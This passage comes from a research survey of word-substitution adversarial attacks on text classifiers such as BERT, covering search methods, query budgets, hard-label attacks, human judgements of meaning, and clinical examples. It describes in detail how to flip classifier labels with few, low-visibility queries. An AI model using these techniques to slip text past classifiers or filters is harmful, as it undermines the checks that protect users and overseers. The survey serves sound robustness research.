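Removing the sentence-similarity filter made much less difference. Accuracy after the attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB, and the attack needed about a fifth fewer queries. But some replacements were worse. In a review that compared a film to "a south of the border melrose place", the full attack replaced "place" with "spot", while the version without the filter used "mise". The filter was still lenient enough to let "expressive" faces become "affective" ones, and the average similarity between original and edited MR reviews was only 0.65.

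### Thesauruses and masked language models

The embeddings that TextFooler uses give each word a single vector, however many meanings it has. WordNet, a lexical database of English, lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), an attack from 2019, takes its candidate replacements from WordNet. For every word in the text, it finds the synonym that lowers the correct label's probability the most. It then weights that drop by the word's saliency, a measure of how much the prediction depends on the word, and replaces words in order, starting with the largest weighted drop.

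PWWS ranks a word highly only if it matters to the classifier and has a synonym that would damage the prediction. TextFooler ranks words before checking whether they have useful replacements. PWWS takes more computation because it has to try the synonyms of every word before making its first edit.

WordNet lists the senses of a word separately, but the attack does not identify which sense a sentence uses. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, ran PWWS on film reviews, and it changed "tremendous skill" to "terrible skill". The two adjectives are synonyms when they mean "extreme", as in "a terrible noise", but not when they describe a director's talent. In another review, "to make the formula feel fresh" became "to crap the formula feel fresh", because one of the listed senses of "make" is to defecate. Clinical notes also contain many words with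 more than one sense, such as "discharge", which can mean a fluid or a patient's release from hospital.

A masked language model can generate replacements that suit the surrounding words. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla classifiers, describes how BAE uses a model in this way. BERT-Attack works similarly, and CLARE can also insert words and merge neighbouring ones. The edited sentences tend to be more fluent, but a word that fits the context need not mean the same as the original. In "the patient reports ___ pain", both "mild" and "severe" fit well. These attacks therefore depend on a separate similarity check to reject opposites, but a sentence encoder is weak at telling opposites apart.

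### Searching more widely, or searching less

If no single edit looks promising, a greedy search can miss a combination of edits that would flip the label. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with a population of copies of the text, each with one word replaced by a close neighbour in embedding space. It scores each copy by the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label, then picks pairs of parents, favouring those with high scores. At each position, a child takes the word from one of its two parents, and the algorithm then replaces one more word in the child. The search stops when a copy changes the label or after a set number of generations.

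The version in *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that reimplements published attacks, uses 60 copies and up to 20 generations. It considers eight candidates per word, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit each position, and edits at most 20% of the words. Scoring 60 copies 20 times takes 1,200 queries, not counting those used to test candidate replacements.

The genetic attack's wider search produced worse results than TextFooler in Jin and colleagues' comparison. Against a recurrent network on IMDB, the genetic attack succeeded 97.0% of the time and edited 14.7% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and edited 5.1%. One likely reason is that the genetic attack chooses where to edit largely at random. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) nevertheless defends random choice as a way to avoid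 local optima, which are edits that no single further change improves. It reports that its own genetic attack, GAversary, lowers accuracy more than other leading techniques.

*Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) compares several attacks on one BERT classifier, using 1,000 IMDB reviews. One of the attacks, from 2020, takes its replacements from HowNet, a database that describes words by small units of meaning. It chooses among them using particle swarm optimisation, which changes a group of candidate texts to be more like the best versions found so far.

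| Attack | Source of candidates | Success rate | Edited-word rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.31% | 3.01% | 805 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 99.58% | 4.23% | 787 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 97.39% | 7.35% | 1,439 |
| TextFooler | Embedding neighbours | 99.01% | 14.06% | 107 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 100.00% | 8.13% | 104,624 |
| Substitution dictionary | Earlier attacks | 99.70% | 5.35% | 27 |

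The particle swarm attack scored 0.42 percentage points higher than BERT-Attack but used more than a hundred times as many queries. BAE and BERT-Attack both use masked language models, but their success rates differ widely, so the source of candidates alone does not determine the outcome, and the rules for accepting an edit also matter.

The TextFooler row is hard to reconcile with other measurements. Jin and colleagues counted 1,134 queries per IMDB review, and *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 733. Ranking the words alone takes about one query per word, or about 215 for a review of average length. Enhos and colleagues may have used shorter texts or counted queries differently. They also let TextFooler use neighbours with a similarity as low as 0.5, whereas Jin and colleagues required 0.7.

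The last row is Enhos and colleagues' attack, which does most of its searching in advance. They took the 200 most frequent words in the IMDB reviews, leaving out stop words and names, and for each word, attacked 100 reviews containing it. From the successful attacks they compiled a dictionary of replacements. A replacement's score rises with how much it lowers the classifier's confidence, how much influence it has in a simplified model of the classifier, and how often it has flipped a label. The score falls if the replacement makes the sentence less similar to the original.

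To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring replacements until the label changes, up to 30, and then undoes any that were unnecessary. A dictionary compiled from a similar model worked nearly as well, with a success rate of 99.29% and 30 queries.

The scores also change with experience. After 2,000 practice attacks, the number of queries fell from 29 to 27, but the average similarity also fell, from 0.96 to 0.94. Enhos and colleagues explain that the adjustment raises a replacement's score for flipping labels whether or not it preserves the meaning, so some replacements that noticeably change the meaning end up with the highest scores.

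Attackers have reason to limit their queries, since online services may charge for each one and an account that submits hundreds of nearly identical texts looks suspicious. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a study of detectors for machine-written text, lists an attack called ABP that uses prior knowledge to rank words, and one version makes no queries.

### Attacks that see only the label

TextFooler's ranking doesn't work with hard-label access, because most deletions leave the label unchanged and so give no information about which words matter. Hard-label attacks instead replace words with random synonyms until the label changes, which usually damages the text badly. They then try to bring the text back towards the original while keeping the new label.

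In the example note, random replacement might produce "agreeable, settled, mild pain", which the linear classifier labels negative. The attack then tries restoring the original words one at a time. Restoring "pleasant" gives a score of -0.2, which is still negative, so the attack keeps the original word. Restoring "comfortable" would make the label positive again, so the attack keeps "settled". The result has one edit, whereas the greedy search made two even though it used the probabilities.

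Longer texts have too many possible word combinations for simple restoration to find the best one, and the published attacks differ mainly in how they improve on restoration. As Guo and colleagues describe them, HLA (2021) runs a genetic algorithm, and TextHoaxer (2022) estimates gradients in embedding space from the labels the classifier returns. HQA-Attack (2024) saves queries by testing one intermediate synonym at each position, instead of the whole set, to find a promising search direction.

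LBA, the attack that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2026, samples from the possible edits. It repeatedly proposes a new synonym for one of the changed words, then decides whether to query the target classifier based on the quality of the resulting text and how often that word's position has contributed to a flip so far. Half of the quality score depends on changing fewer words, and the rest on similarity, grammar and fluency. LBA can compute all of this without the target classifier, so it can reject a poor proposal without using a query. It sometimes accepts a low-scoring proposal at random, which helps the search continue when it gets stuck.

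Guo and colleagues gave each attack on BERT a small, fixed number of queries:

| | MR, 50 queries | Yelp, 200 queries | IMDB, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler | 13.69% | 32.24% | 40.30% |
| Success rate, all hard-label attacks | 90.66% | 97.13% | 87.31% |
| Edited-word rate, HLA | 30.95% | 34.22% | 22.87% |
| Edited-word rate, TextHoaxer | 21.56% | 17.22% | 14.14% |
| Edited-word rate, HQA-Attack | 25.15% | 23.68% | 17.85% |
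| Edited-word rate, LBA | 14.03% | 8.15% | 4.21% |

The hard-label attacks have identical success rates because they all used the same random starting procedure. They beat TextFooler, which receives more information but uses about 215 of its 400 queries on an average IMDB review before it changes a word. With 150 queries per MR review, TextFooler's success rate rose to 73.24%, compared with 94.61% for the hard-label attacks.

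A success in this table only means that BERT's label changed. When Guo and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o as a judge, it correctly labeled 91.5% of the original MR reviews but only 66.20% of the versions edited by LBA and 60.61% of those edited by HLA. Many of the edits to these short reviews probably changed the sentiment or made it unclear. On the longer Yelp reviews, GPT-4o's accuracy fell much less, from 98.4% to 94.67% for LBA. Even a successful edit that preserves the sentiment can look absurd, as when LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks" in a restaurant review.

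### Measuring what a single word can do

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) examined the successful edits that three attacks made to MR reviews to fool a BERT classifier. Only one word had changed in 49.2% of TextFooler's successes, 66.6% of BAE's and 66.2% of CLARE's. The shares were lower for news articles sorted by topic, at 17.0%, 35.8% and 38.6%. The same words also recurred across edits. For example, the classifier repeatedly mistook business stories for technology news when "online" was inserted.

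To measure this weakness, Xu and colleagues defined a quantity κ (kappa, unrelated to the agreement statistics of the same name) for each word w in the classifier's vocabulary. κ(w) is the share of correctly classified sentences in which replacing a single word with w can change the classifier's label.

A second quantity, ρ (rho), describes the whole classifier. It is the share of sentence-word pairs for which no position works. Each pair either allows a flip or does not, so ρ equals 1 minus the average κ. For a vocabulary V of |V| words,

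ρ = 1 - (1/|V|) × Σ κ(w).

Consider four sentences and a vocabulary of three words:

| | "dull" | "settled" | "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | flips | flips | no flip |
| Sentence 2 | flips | no flip | no flip |
| Sentence 3 | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| Sentence 4 | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| κ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The average κ is 0.25, so ρ is 0.75. Counting the cells gives the same answer, since 9 of the 12 pairs show no flip. An attacker who can choose among the three words will still flip two of the four sentences, a success rate of 50%. A classifier can have a high ρ and still be vulnerable because ρ averages over all words, while the attacker needs only one that works.

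The gap is much wider with a real vocabulary. Xu and colleagues computed the exact values for BERT on MR reviews, which took 115 hours on a graphics processor because the vocabulary has about 30,000 words. They found a ρ of 83.8%, so the average word could flip about one sentence in six. Of all the words, 95% could flip at least 12.4% of the sentences, and the most powerful 0.1% could flip up to 49.4%. If an attacker had 50 words that each independently flipped a third of the sentences, almost no sentence would withstand all 50.

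Xu and colleagues point out that neither κ nor ρ accounts for meaning or fluency. Replacing "brilliant" with "dull" counts as a flip even though the new label is correct. A classifier that agreed with human readers about every sentence would therefore have a ρ below 1, and nobody knows what the ideal value is. A classifier trained to raise ρ could score well by ignoring genuine changes of sentiment.

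SP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues built on these measures, also checks meaning and fluency. It first estimates κ for the whole vocabulary. Trying every word in every position would take too long, so it hides one position at a time and uses the classifier's gradient there to predict the effect of each possible word, much as HotFlip does for letters. It then tests only the promising substitutions on the classifier.

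For each sentence, SP-Attack substitutes each of the 50 words with the highest κ at every position and tests a sample of the results. It stops after finding 50 versions that change the label, or when it runs out of candidates. It then chooses the successful version with the best combination of fluency and similarity to the original. The attack needs white-box access only during preparation, to compute the gradients. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list of powerful words and leak it to people who can only submit texts.

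By changing a single word, SP-Attack succeeded on 93.5% of the MR reviews that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 90.0% for CLARE and 72.4% for TextFooler. Human annotators judged that most of SP-Attack's edits kept the original label. CLARE changed only one word in 66.2% of its successes, or about 60% of the reviews. For roughly a third of the reviews, a single word would have been enough, but CLARE changed more than one word or failed.

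TextFooler's success rate here is lower than the 87% implied by Jin and colleagues' original figures. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the sentence-encoder similarity was above 0.8. The average similarity in the earlier results was 0.65, so many of those successes would probably have failed that test.

### Why one word is often enough

Word-substitution attacks find replacements partly because they have so many options. The MR reviews that Xu and colleagues used have 32 words on average, so with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, an average review has about 960,000 versions that differ from it in one word. Even if only one version in 10,000 changed the label and kept the meaning, the attacker would have 96 to choose from. Pruthi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why one inserted letter does so much damage. However, the number of options does not explain why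 the classifier responds to the wrong words.

Researchers often blame models' reliance on cue words, which are words that happened to go with one label in the training data. Jin and colleagues connect their importance ranking to work by Niven and Kao (2019), who found that BERT picks up on such statistical cues. Jin and colleagues' own test with randomly chosen words supports the idea that a few words largely determine the prediction. But a human reader can also judge a short review from a few words, and may need only "dull" to know what the critic thought. The effect of "online" on business stories is better evidence of reliance on cue words, because the word is a weak sign that a story belongs under technology. It is still one example, and it comes from topic classification rather than sentiment classification.

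Rare words may be another cause, because a classifier that has seldom seen a word in training has had little chance to learn what it implies about sentiment. Enhos and colleagues noticed that replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" was effective at turning a positive review negative, but the reverse replacement did not necessarily help turn a negative review positive. They reversed the replacements that turned positive reviews negative and compared them with those that turned negative reviews positive. Only 5.37% of the combined list appeared in both sets. The researchers attribute this partly to some of the words being rare.

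That would be hard to explain with the linear classifier, where reversing a replacement always moves the score back by the same amount. However, Enhos and colleagues built their dictionary by starting from the 200 most frequent words, so they had few chances to record a common word replacing a rare one. This may partly explain the small overlap. A cleaner test would compare rare and common synonyms that human readers rate as equally close to the original.

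Small margins are a third possible explanation. As in the linear example, one replacement can flip a label only if the original score is close enough to the boundary. This would explain the smaller share of single-word successes on news articles, which average 43 words and often contain several words that indicate the topic. But the news task also has four classes instead of two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin. A direct test would be to sort sentences by original score and check whether single-word flips are concentrated near the boundary.

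Jin and colleagues found that edited versions of full-length film reviews that fooled one classifier mostly did not fool another. Their recurrent network correctly classified 85.1% of the edited reviews that had fooled BERT, and BERT correctly classified 87.9% of those that had fooled the recurrent network. If the edited reviews were simply ambiguous, different classifiers should tend to fail on the same ones. The results suggest that the weak points come largely from what each model learned in training and not from the reviews themselves.

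## Whether the edited text keeps its meaning for human readers

An attack program counts every changed label as a success, even when the new label is correct for the edited text. To separate these cases from real adversarial examples, researchers need people to read the edited texts.

### What the designers of the attacks asked

Jin and colleagues showed two university-educated native English speakers 100 film-review sentences that TextFooler had edited to fool a recurrent network, mixed in with the originals. The judges' labels for the original and edited sentences agreed 92% of the time, and they rated the grammar of the edited sentences slightly lower, at 4.01 out of 5 compared with 4.22 for the originals. They also rated each edited sentence as similar to its original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average score was 0.91.

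Panels this small were normal. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists three judges each for HotFlip, BAE, BERT-Attack and the particle swarm attack, five for CLARE, six for PWWS and none for DeepWordBug. TextBugger was the exception, with 297 workers. A 2019 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, had already noted that an edit must not change the correct output for a text, and that few attacks took this into account.

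Some later checks were also favourable. *PromptRobust* (2023) studied edits to the instructions people give language models. Five volunteers compared 100 edited instructions with the originals and judged that at least 85% kept their meaning. However, the researchers had tuned each attack to preserve meaning, and instructions are a different kind of text from reviews.

### Four tests that give different answers

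An edit can preserve a text in at least four senses. Readers may give the edited version the same label as the original, understand it to mean the same thing, find its wording natural, or not notice the change.

An edit can preserve a text's topic or sentiment while changing its facts or breaking its grammar. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reproduces an example in which TextFooler changed a news item about arthritis patients in Singapore to describe bursitis patients in Malaysia. A reader might still file the item under the same topic, but the facts are different. TextFooler also changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", which is still negative but ungrammatical. It changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical, but few people would write it.

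Dyrmishi and colleagues ran all four tests on the same attacks. They recruited 378 adults, about half of them through a crowdsourcing site, and used film and business reviews of up to 50 words. The edited reviews came from nine word-substitution attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant first labelled five edited and five unedited reviews, rated how clear they were, and said whether a person had written them or a computer had altered them. Later in the questionnaire, participants compared edited reviews with their originals.

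| | Given the correct label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Clarity (1 to 4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited reviews | 88.8% | | 3.44 | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 2.72 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 2.26 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 2.40 | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 1.99 | 2.34 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 2.64 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 2.88 | 55.9% |
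| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 2.60 | 60.3% |

TextFooler nearly always preserved the sentiment, but most readers noticed that something was wrong. Edits by BAE and CLARE aroused less suspicion, but readers assigned the original label only slightly more often than chance. Both attacks take their replacements from masked language models, which are better at fluency than at preserving meaning.

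Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study disagreed with the official label on 28% of the edited texts and 11% of the unedited ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points. Their conclusion that 28% of the edits changed how people classified the text therefore overstates the effect. The sample also contained a larger share of heavily edited texts than the attacks would normally produce, because the researchers drew equally from every level of editing up to 40% of the words. Heavier editing made reviews less clear and more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the correct label.

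The study reports, surprisingly, that people were less suspicious of reviews they considered ungrammatical. But the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "no" meant that it contained errors. If the analysis took "yes" to mean errors, the finding is backwards, and people were more suspicious of ungrammatical reviews.

### When the "synonym" changes the correct label

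*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows how TextFooler edited a positive film review to fool BERT. The original said the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling", "romantic" to "sappy" and "ride" to "motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative.

In the notation used earlier, F(X) and Y(X) are both "positive", and F(X') is "negative". The attack program treats Y(X') as still "positive" and so records an error. But a critic who calls a film baffling and sappy is complaining about it, so most readers would probably say that Y(X') is "negative" too. If so, BERT was right both times, and a classifier that resisted the edit by still answering "positive" would be worse.

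In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the edit changed the meaning. One review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT gave it an 84% probability of being negative. TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT became 99.8% confident that the review was positive. The two words are nearly interchangeable in "she had hardly arrived" and "she had just arrived". But before "memorable", "hardly" means "not very", while "just" could mean either "barely" or "simply". This ambiguity makes it hard to justify either BERT's confidence or the assumption that the correct label stayed the same.

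### Asking directly about meaning

Morris and colleagues suspected that the favourable early ratings were partly due to how the question was worded. People tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the remaining words reverse the meaning. The team therefore highlighted the differences between the original and edited texts and asked people how much they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning".

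Morris and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether edited texts kept their original meaning. They collected ten answers for each of 100 edited texts per attack and dataset. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack 2.70. Both averages were below 4 ("agree"), the minimum they had proposed for a valid edit.

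For single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler's edits averaged 3.37, which converts to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues found 0.91 for the same kind of text. The two sets of edits came from attacks on different models, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge substitutions one at a time. They used four attacks on BERT classifiers for news topics and Yelp reviews, and took 100 substitutions from each attack. Five workers saw each substitution highlighted in a fragment of about 11 words and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that it preserved the meaning.

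| Attack | Average rating (1 to 7) | Substitutions rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") | Estimated share of successful edits in which every substitution is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly lower |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is the source of a striking claim, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. No one rated whole texts to obtain it. Hauser and colleagues calculated it from the ratings of single substitutions. Let v be the share of an attack's substitutions that people accept, and p(i) the share of its successful edits that change exactly i words. If every substitution in a text has to be acceptable, then

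P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × v^i.

With v = 0.24, the estimated probability falls from 24% for a text with one substitution to 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three.

The formula treats substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but expect the estimate to be too high, if anything, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes than one. But it could also be too low, because some texts are probably easier to edit well than others and acceptable substitutions may cluster in them. In the extreme case, if every text had the same number of substitutions and the acceptable ones all fell in the same texts, 24% of TextFooler's edited texts would be valid instead of 4%.

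The calculation also uses a stricter standard than is needed to keep the correct label the same. Changing "film" to "documentary" alters the meaning of a review but not its sentiment. So TextFooler can fail this test on most of its edits even though, as Dyrmishi and colleagues found, 86% of them leave the correct label unchanged.

People asked whether an edit preserves meaning can misjudge it. In a trial run, many of Hauser and colleagues' workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning, apparently because both words fit in "Today was a good day". The researchers had to add a warning to the instructions.

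### Why automatic checks accept bad edits

An attack's automatic checks are supposed to reject changes like "riveting" to "baffling". Chiang and Lee used edited news articles to examine why these checks often fail. One reason is that the lists of candidate replacements contain few real synonyms.

PWWS ignores word senses, so in "I highly recommend it" it might replace "recommend" with "urge" as readily as with "commend". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 PWWS substitutions and found that only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and most of the rest were different forms of the same word. The researchers used software to identify word senses, and its mistakes would shift some words between groups, but they are unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

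They also looked at the 30 nearest neighbours in the adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the original word. The remaining 27 or so were none of these, though some could still be reasonable replacements that WordNet doesn't list. No human judges assessed them. BERT's suggestions included even fewer synonyms and an occasional antonym.

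The next safeguard is usually a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old and new words. Ordinary embeddings are poor at rejecting antonyms, but the adjusted ones largely fix this. Chiang and Lee scored how well a similarity threshold separated true synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.980 for antonyms, 0.627 for synonyms of the wrong sense, and 0.433 for other forms of the same word. The last score is below chance because "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than "commend" is. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of tense or number over real synonyms.

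Sentence encoders process context, but they can still miss changes in meaning that word embeddings miss, because one changed word has little effect on a vector that represents the whole sentence. As a rough model, suppose an encoder averages 15 word vectors that are equal in length and orthogonal to one another. If one is replaced with a new vector of the same length that is orthogonal to the rest, the cosine similarity between the old and new averages is 14/15, or about 0.93. The version of TextFooler that Hauser and colleagues tested accepts any similarity above 0.878.

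Real encoders are more complicated, but Chiang and Lee found a similar pattern. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The average similarity generally stayed above 0.80 even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones. They note that most encoders aren't trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) treats this as a vulnerability in its own right and attacks the encoders by searching for antonym swaps that keep the similarity score as high as possible.

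Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per item. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people who could see the original said that 40.6% of the edited reviews contained new grammar errors, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

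### How much success survives stricter limits

Morris and colleagues tested automatic limits that match human judgement more closely. They used people's ratings to set a minimum similarity of 0.90 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the original and edited passages. They kept TextFooler's search method and added LanguageTool to reject edits that introduced grammar errors. The table shows the results against BERT, including those for versions of the strict attack with one limit removed.

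| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), original TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), strict limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Strict, without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Strict, without the passage limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
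| Strict, without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points, mostly because of the limit on word similarity.

The same experiments show that TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic attack came from its looser limits on edits. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, but the two attacks differed in both their limits and their search methods. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, the genetic search had slightly higher success rates on MR reviews, at 95.0% compared with 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% compared with 10.6% under the strict ones. However, it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

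Jin and colleagues' pseudocode for TextFooler also inflates the attack's success rate by letting the text drift gradually from the original. When Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler's similarity filter compare every version with the original text, at almost the same threshold, the success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 90.5% to 49.2%. With minimum similarities of 0.80 for words and 0.90 for passages, it fell to 11.1%.

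These lower figures only approximate how often a valid edit exists. Hauser and colleagues point out that limits as strict as 0.90 and 0.98 also exclude some substitutions that people consider acceptable. With an average rating of about 4, individual edits may still change the meaning. Some of the surviving edits are also ungrammatical, because a high word threshold favours other forms of the same word and LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms. In one of Chiang and Lee's examples, the strict attack changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" in a headline.

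But some of the remaining successful attacks are convincing. Morris and colleagues' strict attack reversed BERT's prediction for a review that told readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack by changing only "film" to "films". The edited sentence is a little odd but gives the same advice.

A better source of edits might find more examples like this, though it isn't clear that people are one. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared edits made by people and by algorithms. The human edits were about as natural and took far fewer attempts, but they preserved the sentiment less well. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used language models to choose the replacements, and reports that both human judges and GPT-4 preferred the results to earlier attacks by a wide margin.

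### Whether an attacker needs natural text

Critics of the attacks mostly focus on human readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a phishing email with awkward vocabulary will make its target suspicious, and that hate speech nobody recognises as hateful fails in its purpose. Text in such attacks must get past the classifier and still have its intended effect on the reader.

Other attackers don't need to hide their edits from readers. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal copies of documents. The recipients know that someone has altered the file, and don't mind as long as they can understand it. Clumsy wording also doesn't matter to the attacker when a program sorts reviews or notes before anyone reads them. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right standard depends on the attacker and the target, and say they do not mean to rank any attack as worse than its designers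 claimed.

A wrong label on a clumsy but readable text is still an error. A classifier for real documents should be able to handle awkward phrasing, because people also write that way. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants thought a computer had altered 21% of the unedited reviews.

This defence works only if the edited text still has a clear correct label, which the "sappy motorbike" example does not. Hauser and colleagues also object that nonsensical edits reveal little about how a model handles ordinary language, and would prefer a 10% to 20% success rate with valid examples to 80% to 90% with invalid ones. The replacement words are often extremely rare. In the Yelp training data, the words that TextFooler removed appeared a median of 4,240 times, and the words it inserted a median of 19 times. Failure on such words may be a real flaw in a model, but it is weak evidence that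 the model will fail on the synonyms people normally use.

The reported success rates are therefore too high, but by how much depends on what an edit has to preserve. If it only has to preserve the label human readers would give the text, TextFooler's rates are somewhat too high, and BAE's and CLARE's are much too high. If it also has to preserve the meaning, the rates for all three are far too high.

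Researchers have begun to have people rate the label, meaning and naturalness of edited texts separately, but the panels are still small. Four people did this for *Q-FAKER* (2025), an attack that makes no queries to its target. In 2026 Guo and colleagues used a language model to assess edited texts, and those from their attack, LBA, preserved meaning better and were easier to understand than those from rival attacks, according to that assessment. This comparison ranks the attacks but doesn't show how many of the edits human readers would accept.

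## Experiments on clinical documents

Clinical text is harder to use in these experiments than film reviews, which come with the reviewer's own label and which almost any adult can check for changes in meaning. Researchers who attacked clinical text classifiers have mostly chosen tasks other than sentiment. They have edited discharge summaries to change the predicted diagnosis codes, tweets and medical sentences to hide drug side effects, and pathology reports to change the predicted cancer type. Others have attacked models that predict hospital readmission or, as in *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation*, sort texts by medical specialty. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are small by today's standards.

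### Drug reviews and patients' comments

Hardly anyone seems to have measured how often small edits reverse the sentiment label of a drug review, a patient's comment or a nursing note. There are isolated examples, such as a patient's review of FastMed, a chain of urgent-care clinics, in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022), a paper about attacks in general. The label changed from positive to negative when the attack replaced "wonderful" with "wondrous" and "quickly" with "sooner". The edited review still thanked the staff for caring, so the new label was wrong. Pervez, Nahar and Salam (2021), in *Consequences of Adversarial Machine Learning (AML) Attack on Text Classifier*, warn that attacks on drug reviews could mislead patients about which drugs suit them, since chatbots and other automated systems classify such reviews for their users.

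The closest experiment on drug reviews left the label alone on purpose. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on a collection of 215,063 drug reviews with ratings from 1 to 10. They attacked the explanation that accompanies each prediction, a list of numbers showing how much each word pushed the classifier towards its answer. If A(s) is this list for a text s and A(s') is the list for an edited version, they measure the fragility of the explanation as

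r(s) = max [ d(A(s'), A(s)) / d_s(s', s) ],

where the maximum is over nearby edited texts that receive the same predicted label as the original. The numerator is the change in the explanation and the denominator is the change in the text, so r is large when a tiny edit transforms the explanation.

One reviewer gave the antidepressant Zoloft 4 out of 10 and wrote about not feeling "much better or happier". When the attack changed "happier" to "anything", the cosine similarity between the old and new explanations was -0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and -1 the exact opposite. Words that had counted towards the rating now counted against it. The classifier's confidence in a rating of 4 stayed at 100%, but this doesn't show that the rating was hard to change, because the search rejected any edit that changed it. The explanation may also have changed partly because of the method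 used to compute it. Evidence on whether edits change labels in medical text has to come from other tasks.

### Typos in discharge summaries

For billing, American hospitals describe each patient's stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Human coders assign the codes by reading the discharge summary, which takes 25 to 43 minutes per patient. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) attacked a convolutional network that assigned the codes automatically. They trained the network on summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital.

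The researchers kept only the 50 most common codes because they considered rare codes too easy to attack. A model may recognise a rare code by one or two keywords, which an attacker could add or delete. They measured top-five precision, the share of the network's five highest-ranked codes that were correct. On unedited summaries it was 0.62, or about three of the five codes.

The attack had white-box access and used gradients to pick the word with the most influence on the loss. It generated every typo that a single insertion, deletion, swap or neighbouring-key substitution could make in that word, kept the one that lowered precision the most, and then moved on to another word. For comparison, Raja and Tuwani also ran a version that picked the words at random.

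| Typos per summary | Top-five precision, words chosen at random | Top-five precision, words chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.592 | 0.549 |
| 20 | 0.574 | 0.462 |
| 30 | 0.567 | 0.377 |

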